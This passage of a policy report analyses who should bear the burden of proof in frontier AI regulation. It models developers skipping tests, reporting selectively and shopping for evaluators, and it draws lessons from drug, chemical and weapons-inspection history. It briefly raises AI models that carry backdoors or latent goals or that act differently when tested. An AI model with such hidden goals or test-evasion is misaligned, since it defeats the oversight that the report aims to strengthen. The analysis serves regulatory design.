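If the state must prove danger and testing is optional, the developer can release the model untested and earn the full $1 billion. If it tests and has to report the result, there is a 4% chance that it finds the knowledge and loses the sale. Testing therefore costs $50 million on average, with $10 million for the test and $40 million in lost sales. Even if the test were free, the developer would lose $40 million on average by running it. A developer that sees a 50% chance that its model has the knowledge would lose $410 million on average by testing, so the incentive not to test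 is strongest for developers with the most reason to suspect their models.

Liability could reverse this if the damages were large enough. The developer has a 4% chance of finding a hazard, in which case it can give up $1 billion in sales to avoid paying damages. To recover the $10 million, it would have to expect damages of more than $1.25 billion from releasing a hazardous model. If such a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the disaster would have to cost the developer $1.25 trillion. Few companies could pay that, and those that couldn't would have less reason to worry about it.

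If the developer must show that its model is safe, and a clean test is enough for approval, it will test, because otherwise it earns nothing. A developer that already knows its model is hazardous will test too. Its model passes 20% of the time, so a $10 million test brings in $200 million on average.

The developer can do better by repeating the test. If it can run five independent tests and show the regulator only one, its chance of getting at least one clean result is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Even after paying for all five, it gains more than $620 million on average. If it had to report all five and the regulator required every one to be clean, its chance of approval would be 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

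Selective reporting also misleads a regulator when the developer doesn't know whether its model has hazardous knowledge. A regulator who sees one clean result from a test that detects such knowledge 80% of the time will put the chance that the model has it at about 1%. But if the developer was prepared to run the test up to five times to get a clean result, the procedure would detect the knowledge only 33% of the time, and the chance is 3.4%, above the 2% limit imagined earlier. In practice the five tests would share some blind spots, so the effect would be smaller.

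A rebuttable presumption that keeps the model off the market until the developer rebuts it creates the same incentives as approval. Suppose instead that the presumption imposes duties costing $100 million, that a clean test removes them, and that finding a hazard leaves them in place without leading to a ban. The developer with a 5% suspicion that its model is hazardous then gains $86 million on average by testing. The one that knows its model is hazardous gains only $10 million on average, because its test is much less likely to come back clean.

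A presumption also gives developers reasons to test poorly or not at all. In Thayer's version, any respectable evidence defeats the presumption, so the developer will look for the weakest test that counts as respectable. If that test had a detection rate of 20%, a hazardous model would pass it 80% of the time. In the EU's version, low scores are the best rebuttal, so a provider has a reason not to try very hard to bring out what its model can do. A developer just below the compute threshold has no legal reason to test at all.

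If the law requires the same safeguards whatever the tests show, testing the model for the property costs $10 million and doesn't change what the developer must do. The developer has no regulatory reason to test, but it also has no reason to hide what it finds. It might test anyway to learn which subjects its safeguards need to cover. The developer is instead tempted to report selectively on tests of the safeguards. For example, it could hire five red teams and report only the one that failed to break in.

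The table shows the developer's average gain from running one test and reporting the result, compared with not testing. A minus sign means the developer does better by not testing.

| Rule | Developer with a 5% suspicion | Developer that knows its model is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| State must prove danger | −$50 million | −$810 million |
| Developer must show safety | +$950 million | +$190 million |
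| Presumption with $100 million of duties | +$86 million | +$10 million |
| Safeguards required regardless | −$10 million | −$10 million |

Real developers care about more than the money from a release. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent under their own policies, and both published partly unwelcome results. Reputation, fear of lawsuits and staff members' consciences presumably all contributed. The example therefore exaggerates how badly a typical developer would behave, but a rule about catastrophes also has to work for the least careful developers.

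### Making a bluff unprofitable

In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates and colleagues treat approval as a contract between a regulator and a company with private information. If companies expect to profit from seeking approval for products they know are bad, the regulator may receive so many that even a small error rate leads it to approve many of them. They argue that companies could exploit some of the US Food and Drug Administration's routes to approval in this way for very profitable drugs.

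*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls a testing procedure "incentive compatible" if it discourages companies that know their drug is a placebo from running a trial. The usual procedure, with a fixed threshold for statistical significance, doesn't guarantee this. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) analyses how to choose the threshold so that a trial costs such a company more than it can expect to gain. A regulator can't choose this threshold from the statistics alone, because the share of false approvals also depends on what applicants know and stand to win, as *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) emphasizes.

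In the example, bluffing becomes unprofitable when the chance of passing falls below 1%, since the test costs 1% of $1 billion. A single test would need a detection rate above 99%. Three independent tests with 80% detection rates would also be enough if the developer had to pass and report all of them. A hazardous model would pass all three 0.8% of the time, for an expected return of $8 million, which is less than the cost of the first test. A developer who saw a 5% chance that its model was hazardous would still expect to make about $920 million. Charging $200 million to apply would also deter bluffing, but it would shut out small companies with harmless models.

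The regulator could also limit how much a developer can earn by passing a test. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) considers a regulator who decides how widely a company may market a treatment, not just whether the company may market it. After one clean test, an AI regulator could cap the developer's earnings at $50 million, where a bluff would only break even, and raise the cap after further tests. This wouldn't work for a downloadable model, or for a backdoor that could do its damage while sales were still small.

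These methods deter only developers that know something is wrong with their model. A developer that has carefully avoided finding out will apply without bluffing, so the regulator has only the tests to rely on.

### When the regulator keeps asking for more

A demanding regulator can also make a company give up too soon. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research bit by bit and an evaluator who decides whether to approve. It compares three arrangements, which roughly match the history of American drug regulation. In the first, the company decides when to stop researching and ask for a single yes or no. In the second, the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence. In the third, the evaluator commits to a standard before research starts.

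An evaluator who can always ask for more evidence sets a very high standard, because the company pays for the research. The company foresees this and abandons some products that further research would have shown to be good. If the evaluator commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard, the company does more research and both sides are better off. So a regulator that required developers to show safety should say beforehand what evidence would be enough.

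If research is free and delay does no harm, commitment gives the ideal result, while company control lets too many bad products through. If research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, company control is better overall, because companies persist longer after discouraging results and good products arrive sooner. In the AI example, a test costs 1% of what the release would earn, so the expense is unlikely to discourage anyone, but delay might, since competitors can overtake a frontier model within months.

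The model's strongest assumption is that everyone sees the research results. Henry and Ottaviani can therefore explain how long a company will keep looking, but not what it will do with a result it would rather hide. They also weigh the company's profits and the evaluator's losses equally, so a regulator who thinks an error could cause a pandemic would need to assign a very large loss to that error before using their ranking.

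### Leaving safety to another company

Often one company develops an AI model and another adapts it, for example to screen patients in a hospital. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask what happens if the law sets a minimum level of safety for only one of the two companies. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, the developer pays for some safety, the specialist that adapts the AI model adds more, and they share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

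If all the costs and revenue rates are 1 and the developer and specialist split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 units of safety without regulation, for a total of 0.5. A law requiring the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4 would lower that total, even though the product already exceeds the requirement. The developer could contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist would have to reach 0.4 alone. The developer's profit would rise from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the product's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

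Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies share revenue in fixed proportions, some weak safety minimum for the specialist alone will backfire in this way. Setting minimums for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to agree to these levels without the law, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement.

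In the model, customers pay for safety, everyone can measure it and nobody breaks the rules. It includes no testing and nothing to conceal, so it doesn't directly show who should bear a burden of proof. But the same temptation could easily arise with evidence. If only the hospital's supplier had to show that the product was safe, the developer could leave the testing to a company with less money and no access to the training data. A law that puts a burden on specialists should therefore put one on developers too.

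### Fixing and registering the tests

A developer that chooses its own test can choose one it expects to pass. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study sellers who pick a test privately and can report a failure as no result. They compare this with a PhD student who doesn't mention a paper she sent to a journal, so employers can't tell whether the journal rejected it or hasn't replied. An AI developer could similarly hide a failed test by saying that its testing software broke down. In their model, sellers tend to choose simple pass-or-fail tests that are too easy, and a regulator can give buyers better information by raising the pass mark.

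It therefore helps if the regulator specifies in advance which version of the model to test, how much elicitation to attempt and what counts as a failure. The regulator should keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to answer only those.

Requiring developers to register every test before it starts deals with those that run five tests and report only one. In the example, it cuts the chance that a hazardous model is approved from 67% to 0.03%. But it is hard to define what counts as a test, because engineers try out prompts on a new model all day. If developers only have to register formal tests, they can try tests out informally first and register the one they expect to pass. The regulator would therefore need to inspect the computer logs from time to time. It would also need a way to resolve false alarms. If each test had a 5% chance of wrongly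 flagging a harmless model, 23% of harmless models would fail at least one of five tests.

Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that heavier penalties for hiding results can make sellers disclose less often. In his model, a seller who hides an estimate of an asset's value owes damages to the buyer. A likely explanation is that buyers will pay more to a seller who disclosed nothing if they expect compensation later. A fine paid to the state wouldn't have that effect, so the result is a reason to choose the penalty carefully rather than drop it.

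A minimum detection rate on planted cases, say 80%, would prevent developers from using tests that find almost nothing. However, *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) argues that a regulator who wants an informed market may prefer a less precise test because more sellers will take it. This matters for voluntary schemes, but if nobody can release a frontier model without the test, there is little reason to make it less precise.

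### Making somebody look

Registration does not help if a developer never tests. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear regulation in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. The law could fine a developer that skips a required test. Where the state must prove danger, the fine would have to exceed $50 million in the example, or $410 million for a developer that puts the chance of danger at 50%.

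The fine could be much smaller if the developer could still sell the model after a finding. If it could remove the hazardous knowledge for $100 million and then release the model, testing would cost it $14 million on average instead of $50 million. A regulator should therefore give developers a chance to fix what they report, as long as someone checks the repair.

It is easy to prove that a developer skipped a test, but harder to prove that it didn't try hard. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A developer given a similar list of AI tests would run them all, but could still avoid learning about anything not on the list. American chemical law has also had trouble with companies that gain nothing by testing.

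Outsiders can look where the developer won't. If they find something 4% of the time and a search costs $10 million, searching is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds $250 million. If the suspected chance that a model has the property is 50%, $25 million would be enough, so rewards would direct outsiders towards the most suspect models. A rival that expected to gain more than a quarter of a blocked model's $1 billion would search without any reward.

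Plambeck and Taylor (2015) study this kind of rivalry in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*. They show that testing by the regulator displaces testing by competitors and can make firms less careful about complying. Relying on competitors to test, with the regulator testing only to verify their reports, works well in industries with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high quality. The frontier AI industry fits this description fairly well.

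But a rival can usually test only what customers can reach. It could find hazardous knowledge that a determined user would also find, and the regulator could quickly verify a transcript of it. It would have almost no chance of finding a backdoor with a random trigger, however large the reward. Rewards therefore work best for finding hazardous knowledge, and they need rules that stop the finder from publishing it.

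### Evaluators whom developers neither choose nor pay

If developers hire the evaluators, as they would under Anthropic's draft bill, they can shop for a favourable one, which repeats the five-test problem with evaluators in place of tests. Dranove and Jin describe the same problem in bond ratings, where issuers choose and pay the rating agencies. More competition among evaluators may make it worse. Research they review shows that shopping can bias the published ratings even when each agency's estimates are unbiased, because issuers disclose only the ratings they like.

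Reputation only partly solves the problem. Evaluators may build a name for accuracy and then exploit it, and some clients prefer evaluators known for leniency. Dranove and Jin mention car emissions inspectors, who may pass a failing car to attract more business. Publicly disclosing conflicts of interest can also backfire, because people don't discount the biased advice enough and advisers may feel freer to exaggerate.

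It would be better for developers to pay a fee to the regulator, which would assign evaluators and pay them the same amount whatever they found. The regulator could also test the evaluators anonymously, as many motor vehicle departments test exhaust inspectors. For example, it could plant hazardous knowledge in one of the models it assigns, without telling the evaluator which one. Evaluators might still go easy on companies they hope to work for later. They would also need as much access to the model as the developer's own staff has.

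Assigned evaluators, required tests and a full record of results look like the most useful combination if a legislature could adopt only a few of these measures. Required tests prevent developers from choosing not to look, while assigned evaluators and a full record make it hard to look selectively. The combination would help least with latent goals, which even honest testing can't yet rule out.

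### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Much of this argument rests on models with invented numbers, and regulators could replace some of those numbers with data. The most useful data would be confidential records of what developers spend on looking for each property, before and after a duty to disclose takes effect. Companies mostly sell the same AI model everywhere, so comparing California with Texas would show little, but comparing spending on different properties within one company might show more. If a law made developers disclose findings about biological weapons but not about hidden goals, and spending fell on tests for the first but not the second, Polinsky and Shavell's worry would have strong support.

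Regulators could use logs to measure how much selective reporting goes on. If 95% of published tests were clean but only 70% of the tests in the logs were, they would know to distrust a single clean result. They could also look for an unusual number of models trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations, which would suggest that developers were avoiding a threshold.

A regulator could test whether being paid by developers affects what evaluators find and report. It would give the same models, with properties deliberately planted in them, to evaluators hired by developers and to evaluators it had assigned. Both groups would have equal access, and neither would know it was a trial. If both found and reported the same share of the planted properties, there would be much less reason to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators.

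A regulator could run an experiment on disclosure. For a randomly chosen half of new models, it would promise developers time to fix anything they reported before it considered a ban. If those developers looked harder and reported more, the regulator should extend the promise to all new models. With so few frontier developers, though, it could take years to tell a real difference from chance.

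## What happened when drug, chemical and weapons rules assigned the burden

There are too few frontier AI developers to test burden-of-proof rules quickly by experiment, but governments have assigned the burden for other hazards since the 1930s. American drug law became much stricter in 1962, so economists could compare the years before and after. American chemical law put the burden on the government, while European chemical law put it on companies. Weapons inspectors have had to judge whether a country was hiding something, which is the nearest equivalent to looking for a backdoor in an AI model.

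### Drug approval before and after 1962

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup, which killed more than 100 people. No law had required the company to test it. The next year Congress passed an act that required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA could refuse the drug if the evidence was inadequate, so the company already bore much of the burden of proof. But the FDA had to object within 60 days, or the company could normally start selling.

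The sedative thalidomide showed how much this rule left to individual officials. When a company applied to sell it in September 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was weak. She kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. A less patient or busier reviewer might have let the 60 days pass. Kelsey still had not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, where the company had only given out samples.

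Congress changed the default in 1962. Since then, a company has had to wait for the FDA's approval, however long it takes, and show in controlled trials that its drug works. The requirement to show that a drug works had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious attempt to measure the cost of the change. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in a libertarian magazine, he concluded that the amendments had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the share that didn't work. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have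 prevented.

Other economists soon disputed the estimate, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the amendments from that of other changes around 1962, including the caution that companies and doctors had learned from thalidomide. Researchers later compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, though the decline was steeper in the United States. So the amendments probably caused only part of the decline.

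Peltzman's finding about ineffective drugs is weaker. He judged how well drugs worked largely by their sales, assuming that doctors would stop prescribing useless ones. But by 1984, an FDA review of drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many were combinations of older medicines, not the new chemicals Peltzman counted. Still, some had sold well for years, which suggests that doctors often couldn't tell when a drug didn't work.

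The dispute continues. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA does more harm than good. Part of its evidence is "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA never reviewed. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. It also notes that people who can't get an approved treatment may turn to an unapproved one, which might be unsafe or useless. Similarly, customers waiting for a tested AI model could download an untested one.

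Critics say the FDA is cautious because it gets more blame for approving a bad drug than for holding back a good one, an imbalance that an AI regulator would also face. Patients who are dying for want of a good drug usually don't know it exists. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, said in 1974 that he couldn't find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. In the late 1980s, however, people with AIDS knew which drugs they were waiting for, and their protests helped speed up approval.

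This history is decent evidence that requiring approval reduces the number of new products. It is much weaker evidence about how many disasters the requirement prevents, because nobody can count the drugs as harmful as thalidomide that companies never submitted.

The comparison with AI is also limited because drug companies have to show that a drug has a benefit, which a trial can detect, not that it is harmless. The FDA weighs that benefit against any harm the trials revealed. Rare side effects often appear only after approval, one patient at a time, and the FDA can then withdraw the drug. An attacker would search for ways to extract a model's hazardous knowledge, but nobody is trying to bring out a drug's side effects. Most uses of a general-purpose model would also be off-label, because it can do almost anything with text.

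### Chemicals that nobody had to test

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1979, companies were already selling about 62,000 of them, and the law let those sales continue. The EPA could order tests on one of these chemicals only if it found that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people or much of the environment might be exposed. It also had to find that the existing data were inadequate.

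By 2005 the EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted five chemicals or chemical groups, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. In 1998 the agency looked for basic safety data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in large amounts. It found a full set for about 7% and none for 43%.

A company that learned its chemical posed a substantial risk had to tell the EPA, but a company that hadn't tested had nothing to report. This gave companies a reason not to test, which is the incentive that worried Polinsky and Shavell. Companies generally didn't have to report tests that found no problem, so the EPA lacked results it could have used to check its methods for predicting which chemicals were toxic.

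A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but didn't have to test it first. Only about 15% of the notices included any health or safety test data, probably because a test could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The EPA therefore estimated toxicity, mainly for new chemicals, from molecules with a similar structure. An AI developer might likewise argue that its model is no more dangerous than a similar one already on sale. In one study of polymers, the estimates were very accurate for harm to rainbow trout, but about a quarter of those for algae growth were wrong.

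Even so, the EPA acted on a much larger share of new chemicals than old ones. If it lacked the information to judge a new chemical that might be risky, it could restrict production until the data arrived. GAO counted some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about 11%. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 of these, sometimes after learning that the EPA planned restrictions or wanted tests. The comparison with five restrictions on 62,000 older chemicals isn't quite fair, because many of the actions on new chemicals were mild and the older ones already had factories and customers. But the second difference is also a reason for an AI regulator to act before release, when nobody yet depends on the model and missing evidence can still count against the developer.

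### The asbestos ruling and the 2016 reform

The EPA's most ambitious attempt to restrict an older chemical was its 1989 ban on most products containing asbestos, which causes lung cancer. The agency worked on the ban for ten years and reviewed more than 100 studies. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and cost $450–800 million.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic, and the standard of proof wasn't high, since the "substantial evidence" the EPA needed could be "something less than the weight of the evidence". The EPA lost because of how much it had to prove. The act required it to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. To justify a ban, it had to show that milder options, such as warning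 labels, would not be enough, but it had compared the ban only with taking no further action.

The judges also objected that the EPA had not weighed the dangers of asbestos substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens. And they thought parts of the ban cost too much for the benefit. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would have saved about three lives at $43–76 million each.

A government can therefore prove a hazard and still lose the argument about what to do. Suppose the Commerce Department convinced a judge that a model used by electricity companies had a backdoor. Under a rule like the one for asbestos, the department would also have to show that keeping the model offline, or having engineers check its code, would not give enough protection. Anthropic's draft bill doesn't require this, but the developer's lawyers would certainly suggest milder measures when the judge weighed the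 harm of an order.

According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the original act. Its officials told GAO that the standard for showing unreasonable risk had generally discouraged them from restricting chemicals already in use. The European Union, meanwhile, banned almost all asbestos by 2005.

Congress rewrote the act in 2016. It removed the words "least burdensome", let the EPA order tests without first finding a risk, and required the agency to review the older chemicals and to decide on each new one before production could start. In 2024, 35 years after its first attempt to ban asbestos, the EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only kind that American companies still imported.

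The reform has helped the EPA less than its supporters hoped. The solvent methylene chloride has killed dozens of people, many of them workers stripping paint. In 2024 the EPA prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and put strict controls on the other 13. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit struck down the whole rule on September 15, 2026. The court also threw out the EPA's finding of risk. The case was the first to test the kind of rule the 2016 reform requires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). A challenge to the chrysotile ban was before the same court in mid-2026.

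An evidence requirement can also count against a regulator that does too little. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that another appeals court sent back a rule on a flame retardant because the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some exposures unregulated. An AI law could likewise require the government to justify leaving a suspect model on the market.

### "No data, no market"

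The European Union reversed the burden of proof in 2007 with a regulation called REACH. Under a rule the regulation calls "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit safety data. The amount of data required rises with the tonnage.

A company could sell a chemical with much of the data missing. ECHA first checks that a file is complete, but not whether the data are any good. It examines only some files more thoroughly. Over ten years, it checked about 7% of files for chemicals in the highest tonnage band and about 4% in the next, according to ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2018). It found at least one failure to comply in 69% and 77% of these, respectively. ECHA deliberately picked files that seemed to have gaps, so these rates show that its selection method worked, but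 they overstate how bad the average file was.

Later checks gave similar results. The Food Packaging Forum, a nonprofit, reports that ECHA asked for more information in 211 of the 286 cases it checked in 2018. Companies mostly comply when asked. In 2017, 85% of the gaps and test proposals that ECHA followed up had led to adequate data. But a company has little reason to pay for an expensive test at the start, because it saves the money if ECHA never checks and usually just has to do the test later if ECHA does.

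The files have improved since then, and Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026) reports steady progress under REACH, though many substances still await a full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports continuing problems with data quality and with companies that don't update their files. Inspectors also found that one in three of the substances they checked in imported mixtures had no registration, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026).

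REACH still did better than the original American act at getting companies to produce evidence. But its record suggests that regulators would have to enforce a burden of proof placed on developers. The Nimrod's safety case failed for a similar reason, because people treated a document as the goal.

An AI regulator would have a large advantage over ECHA because it could read every file closely instead of one in fourteen. A handful of companies release only a few dozen frontier models a year. But toxicologists agree on a list of basic tests, and chemicals can't recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. No such list would show whether a model has a latent goal.

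### Iraq and South Africa

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to let inspectors destroy them. Iraq also had to give up any nuclear weapons programme. Sanctions would stay in place until the Council was satisfied, so Iraq had to persuade the Council that it had nothing left.

Iraq made it very difficult for itself to prove that it had disarmed. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its weapons without inspectors present or proper records. Until 1995 it also denied ever having made biological weapons. When it later said that it had poured its anthrax into the ground years before, the inspectors had no good way to check. Early in 2003 Iraq suggested measuring the traces left in the soil, but the inspectors' experts doubted that this could show how much anthrax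 it had poured there.

By then the inspectors had returned after four years away, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. They carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months and found some empty chemical warheads and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles. About 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent remained "unaccounted for" because Iraq's records were inconsistent. Blix told the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he also did not rule out the possibility.

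The United States and Britain were not satisfied and invaded in March 2003. An American-led team of more than a thousand people then searched the country for over a year and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no biological weapons. Over the following years, soldiers found about 5,000 chemical shells, which were scattered and mostly decayed leftovers from the 1980s.

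The formula for a clean test helps explain why 700 inspections changed so few minds. An official who started out 90% sure that Iraq had stockpiles, and gave the inspectors an even chance of finding them, would still be 82% sure after a clean search. (The 90% and the even chance are invented figures.) Iraq's earlier lies were a sensible reason for a high initial estimate, and its skill at hiding things was a reason to expect a low detection rate. More inspections of the same kind could not have reassured someone who believed that Iraq was moving the weapons around.

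Fear made Iraq's evidence less complete. The American team later reported that Iraqi scientists had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been too frightened to admit it. An engineer who carelessly deleted a model's training logs might also keep quiet, and a regulator would then find the gap suspicious. Legal protection for employees who admit such mistakes would help.

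South Africa had also destroyed its weapons in secret. It took apart its six nuclear bombs around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bombs only in March 1993. However, South Africa had kept the records of its enrichment plant and still had the uranium from the bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could use more than a decade of operating records to work out how much enriched uranium the plant could have made, and compare this with what was in storage. The government also let them go wherever they asked, talk to former staff, and watch workers disable the shafts for a planned nuclear test. The agency reported no indication that anything was missing.

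South Africa also had the advantage that its accusers wanted to be satisfied, whereas by 2003 many people in the American government wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found. The two cases therefore can't show how much difference the records made on their own. But they make it plausible that good records and open access can settle a suspicion that searching alone can't.

For an AI developer, the equivalent is complete training records, which would account for the contractor's deleted files as South Africa's plant records accounted for its uranium. The analogy is weaker for hazardous knowledge and latent goals, because missing uranium shows up in the accounts, while a model's skill or goal may not show up in training records. Iraq's leaders also knew roughly what they had destroyed, whereas a developer may not know what its model contains.

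Inspecting a model is easier in some ways than inspecting a weapons site. Inspectors can copy the model and run thousands of tests at once, and nobody can drive it away while they wait to enter.

### How the IAEA words its conclusions

Iraq also changed how the IAEA works. In the 1980s the agency's inspectors regularly visited Iraqi nuclear sites and confirmed that the material Iraq had declared was still there. After the 1991 war they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at one of those sites. The agency's earlier conclusions had been accurate but covered only what Iraq had chosen to show.

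The IAEA now distinguishes between two conclusions. For most countries with a standard agreement, it reports only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To say this about *all* nuclear material, it wants the country to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It must then find "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities" (IAEA, 2025). The agency reports the result of a search of a certain breadth and doesn't claim to have proved that nothing is hidden.

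In 2024, 137 countries had both a standard agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them and only the narrower one for 61, which it was still evaluating for undeclared material. The agency doesn't treat a country as suspect just because its evaluation is unfinished. The broader conclusion can take years, and Morocco first received it in 2024.

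The agency can also withhold assurance. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites. In June 2025 the head of the IAEA said that, until Iran helped resolve the open questions, the agency could not provide assurance that its nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. This was not a finding that Iran was building a bomb, but it meant that inconclusive evidence was enough to deny Iran a clean report. Governments had to decide how to respond, and later that month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

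An AI regulator could borrow this scheme. An evaluator that tested a model only through its public interface would report that it found no hazardous knowledge in its tests. An evaluator that also had the model's weights, training records and logs could report no indication of a backdoor. If the developer withheld the logs, the evaluator would give no assurance. The law would have to specify which conclusion a developer needed before selling the model. Otherwise each government or customer would decide for itself, as happened with Iraq and Iran.

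The IAEA's wording omits how likely the search was to find hidden material if there was any, which a regulator would want to know. "No indications" could describe a search with a 20% detection rate or one with an 80% rate. The scrapie rules do include such a figure.

### When the time runs out

The rules differed in who paid for the evidence, in what counted as enough, and in what happened if the authorities reached no decision.

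| Rule | Who paid for the evidence | What counted as enough | With no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs from 1938 | The company | Adequate tests of safety | The drug could go on sale after 60 days |
| US drugs from 1962 | The company | Controlled trials showing a benefit, and acceptable risks | The drug stayed off the market |
| US chemicals already on sale, 1976 | The EPA, until it could justify ordering tests | To restrict one, an unreasonable risk and no milder remedy | The chemical stayed on sale |
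| New US chemicals, 1976 | Often nobody | No fixed set of data | Production could start after 90 days |
| EU chemicals from 2007 | The company | A complete file | Sales could start after three weeks |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Mostly Iraq, from its oil sales | Never clearly defined | Sanctions continued |
| The IAEA's broader conclusion | The agency's member states | No indications of hidden material after wide access | The narrower conclusion stood |

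Making companies pay for testing produced more evidence, but it also ended some products. Chemical companies often dropped a new chemical when the EPA asked for tests and they weren't sure of recovering the cost. Testing costs should be less of a problem for a frontier model than for a small company's specialised model.

Iraq's case shows the danger of not defining how much proof is enough. No document specified how many of the missing 1,000 tonnes Iraq had to account for, so its accusers never had to say they were satisfied. A developer facing a regulator with no fixed standard would be in a similar position, though with far less at stake.

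The last column probably matters most when an agency is short of staff. An overworked agency lets products through without proper review if they are allowed unless it objects, as drugs were before 1962, but holds everything up if products need its approval. Since 2016 a company with a new chemical has had to wait for the EPA's decision, and the EPA has usually missed its 90-day deadline. A year's delay would be irritating for a new solvent, but it could amount to a refusal for a frontier model.

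Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. From 1992, drug companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA promised to decide most applications by a target date. Drugs weren't approved automatically if the FDA missed the date, but approvals became much faster. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the target date later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data, but it's plausible that reviewers ask fewer questions when a deadline is close.

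A legislature can allow limited release as a middle option between full release and none. The EPA issued orders that let companies start producing more than 1,200 new chemicals under conditions. Some companies had to protect their workers in specified ways until better data arrived, and some had to run toxicity tests once production reached a certain volume. An AI regulator that ran out of time could likewise let a developer serve a limited number of vetted customers and require further tests before each expansion. That would keep a slow regulator from completely blocking a harmless model, and would limit the damage from a dangerous one. Like other limits on use, these conditions wouldn't work for a downloadable model.

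## Which mistake is worse, and how strong the proof should be

An official who runs out of time or evidence can mistakenly release a model that has the dangerous property or block one that doesn't. Putting the burden of persuasion on developers leads to more wrongful blocks, while putting it on the government leads to more wrongful releases. People who disagree about the burden often disagree about which mistake is worse.

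### When release is worth the risk

Let p be the probability, after all the testing, that the model has the property. Let H be the average harm if it does and goes on sale, and B the benefit of selling it. Blocking the model brings the public nothing. Releasing it brings B, minus H with probability p. So the official should release the model if

p × H < B.

H already allows for the chance that nobody misuses the model, so a 1 in 10 chance of a $1 trillion disaster counts as $100 billion. B includes customers' gains as well as the company's profit.

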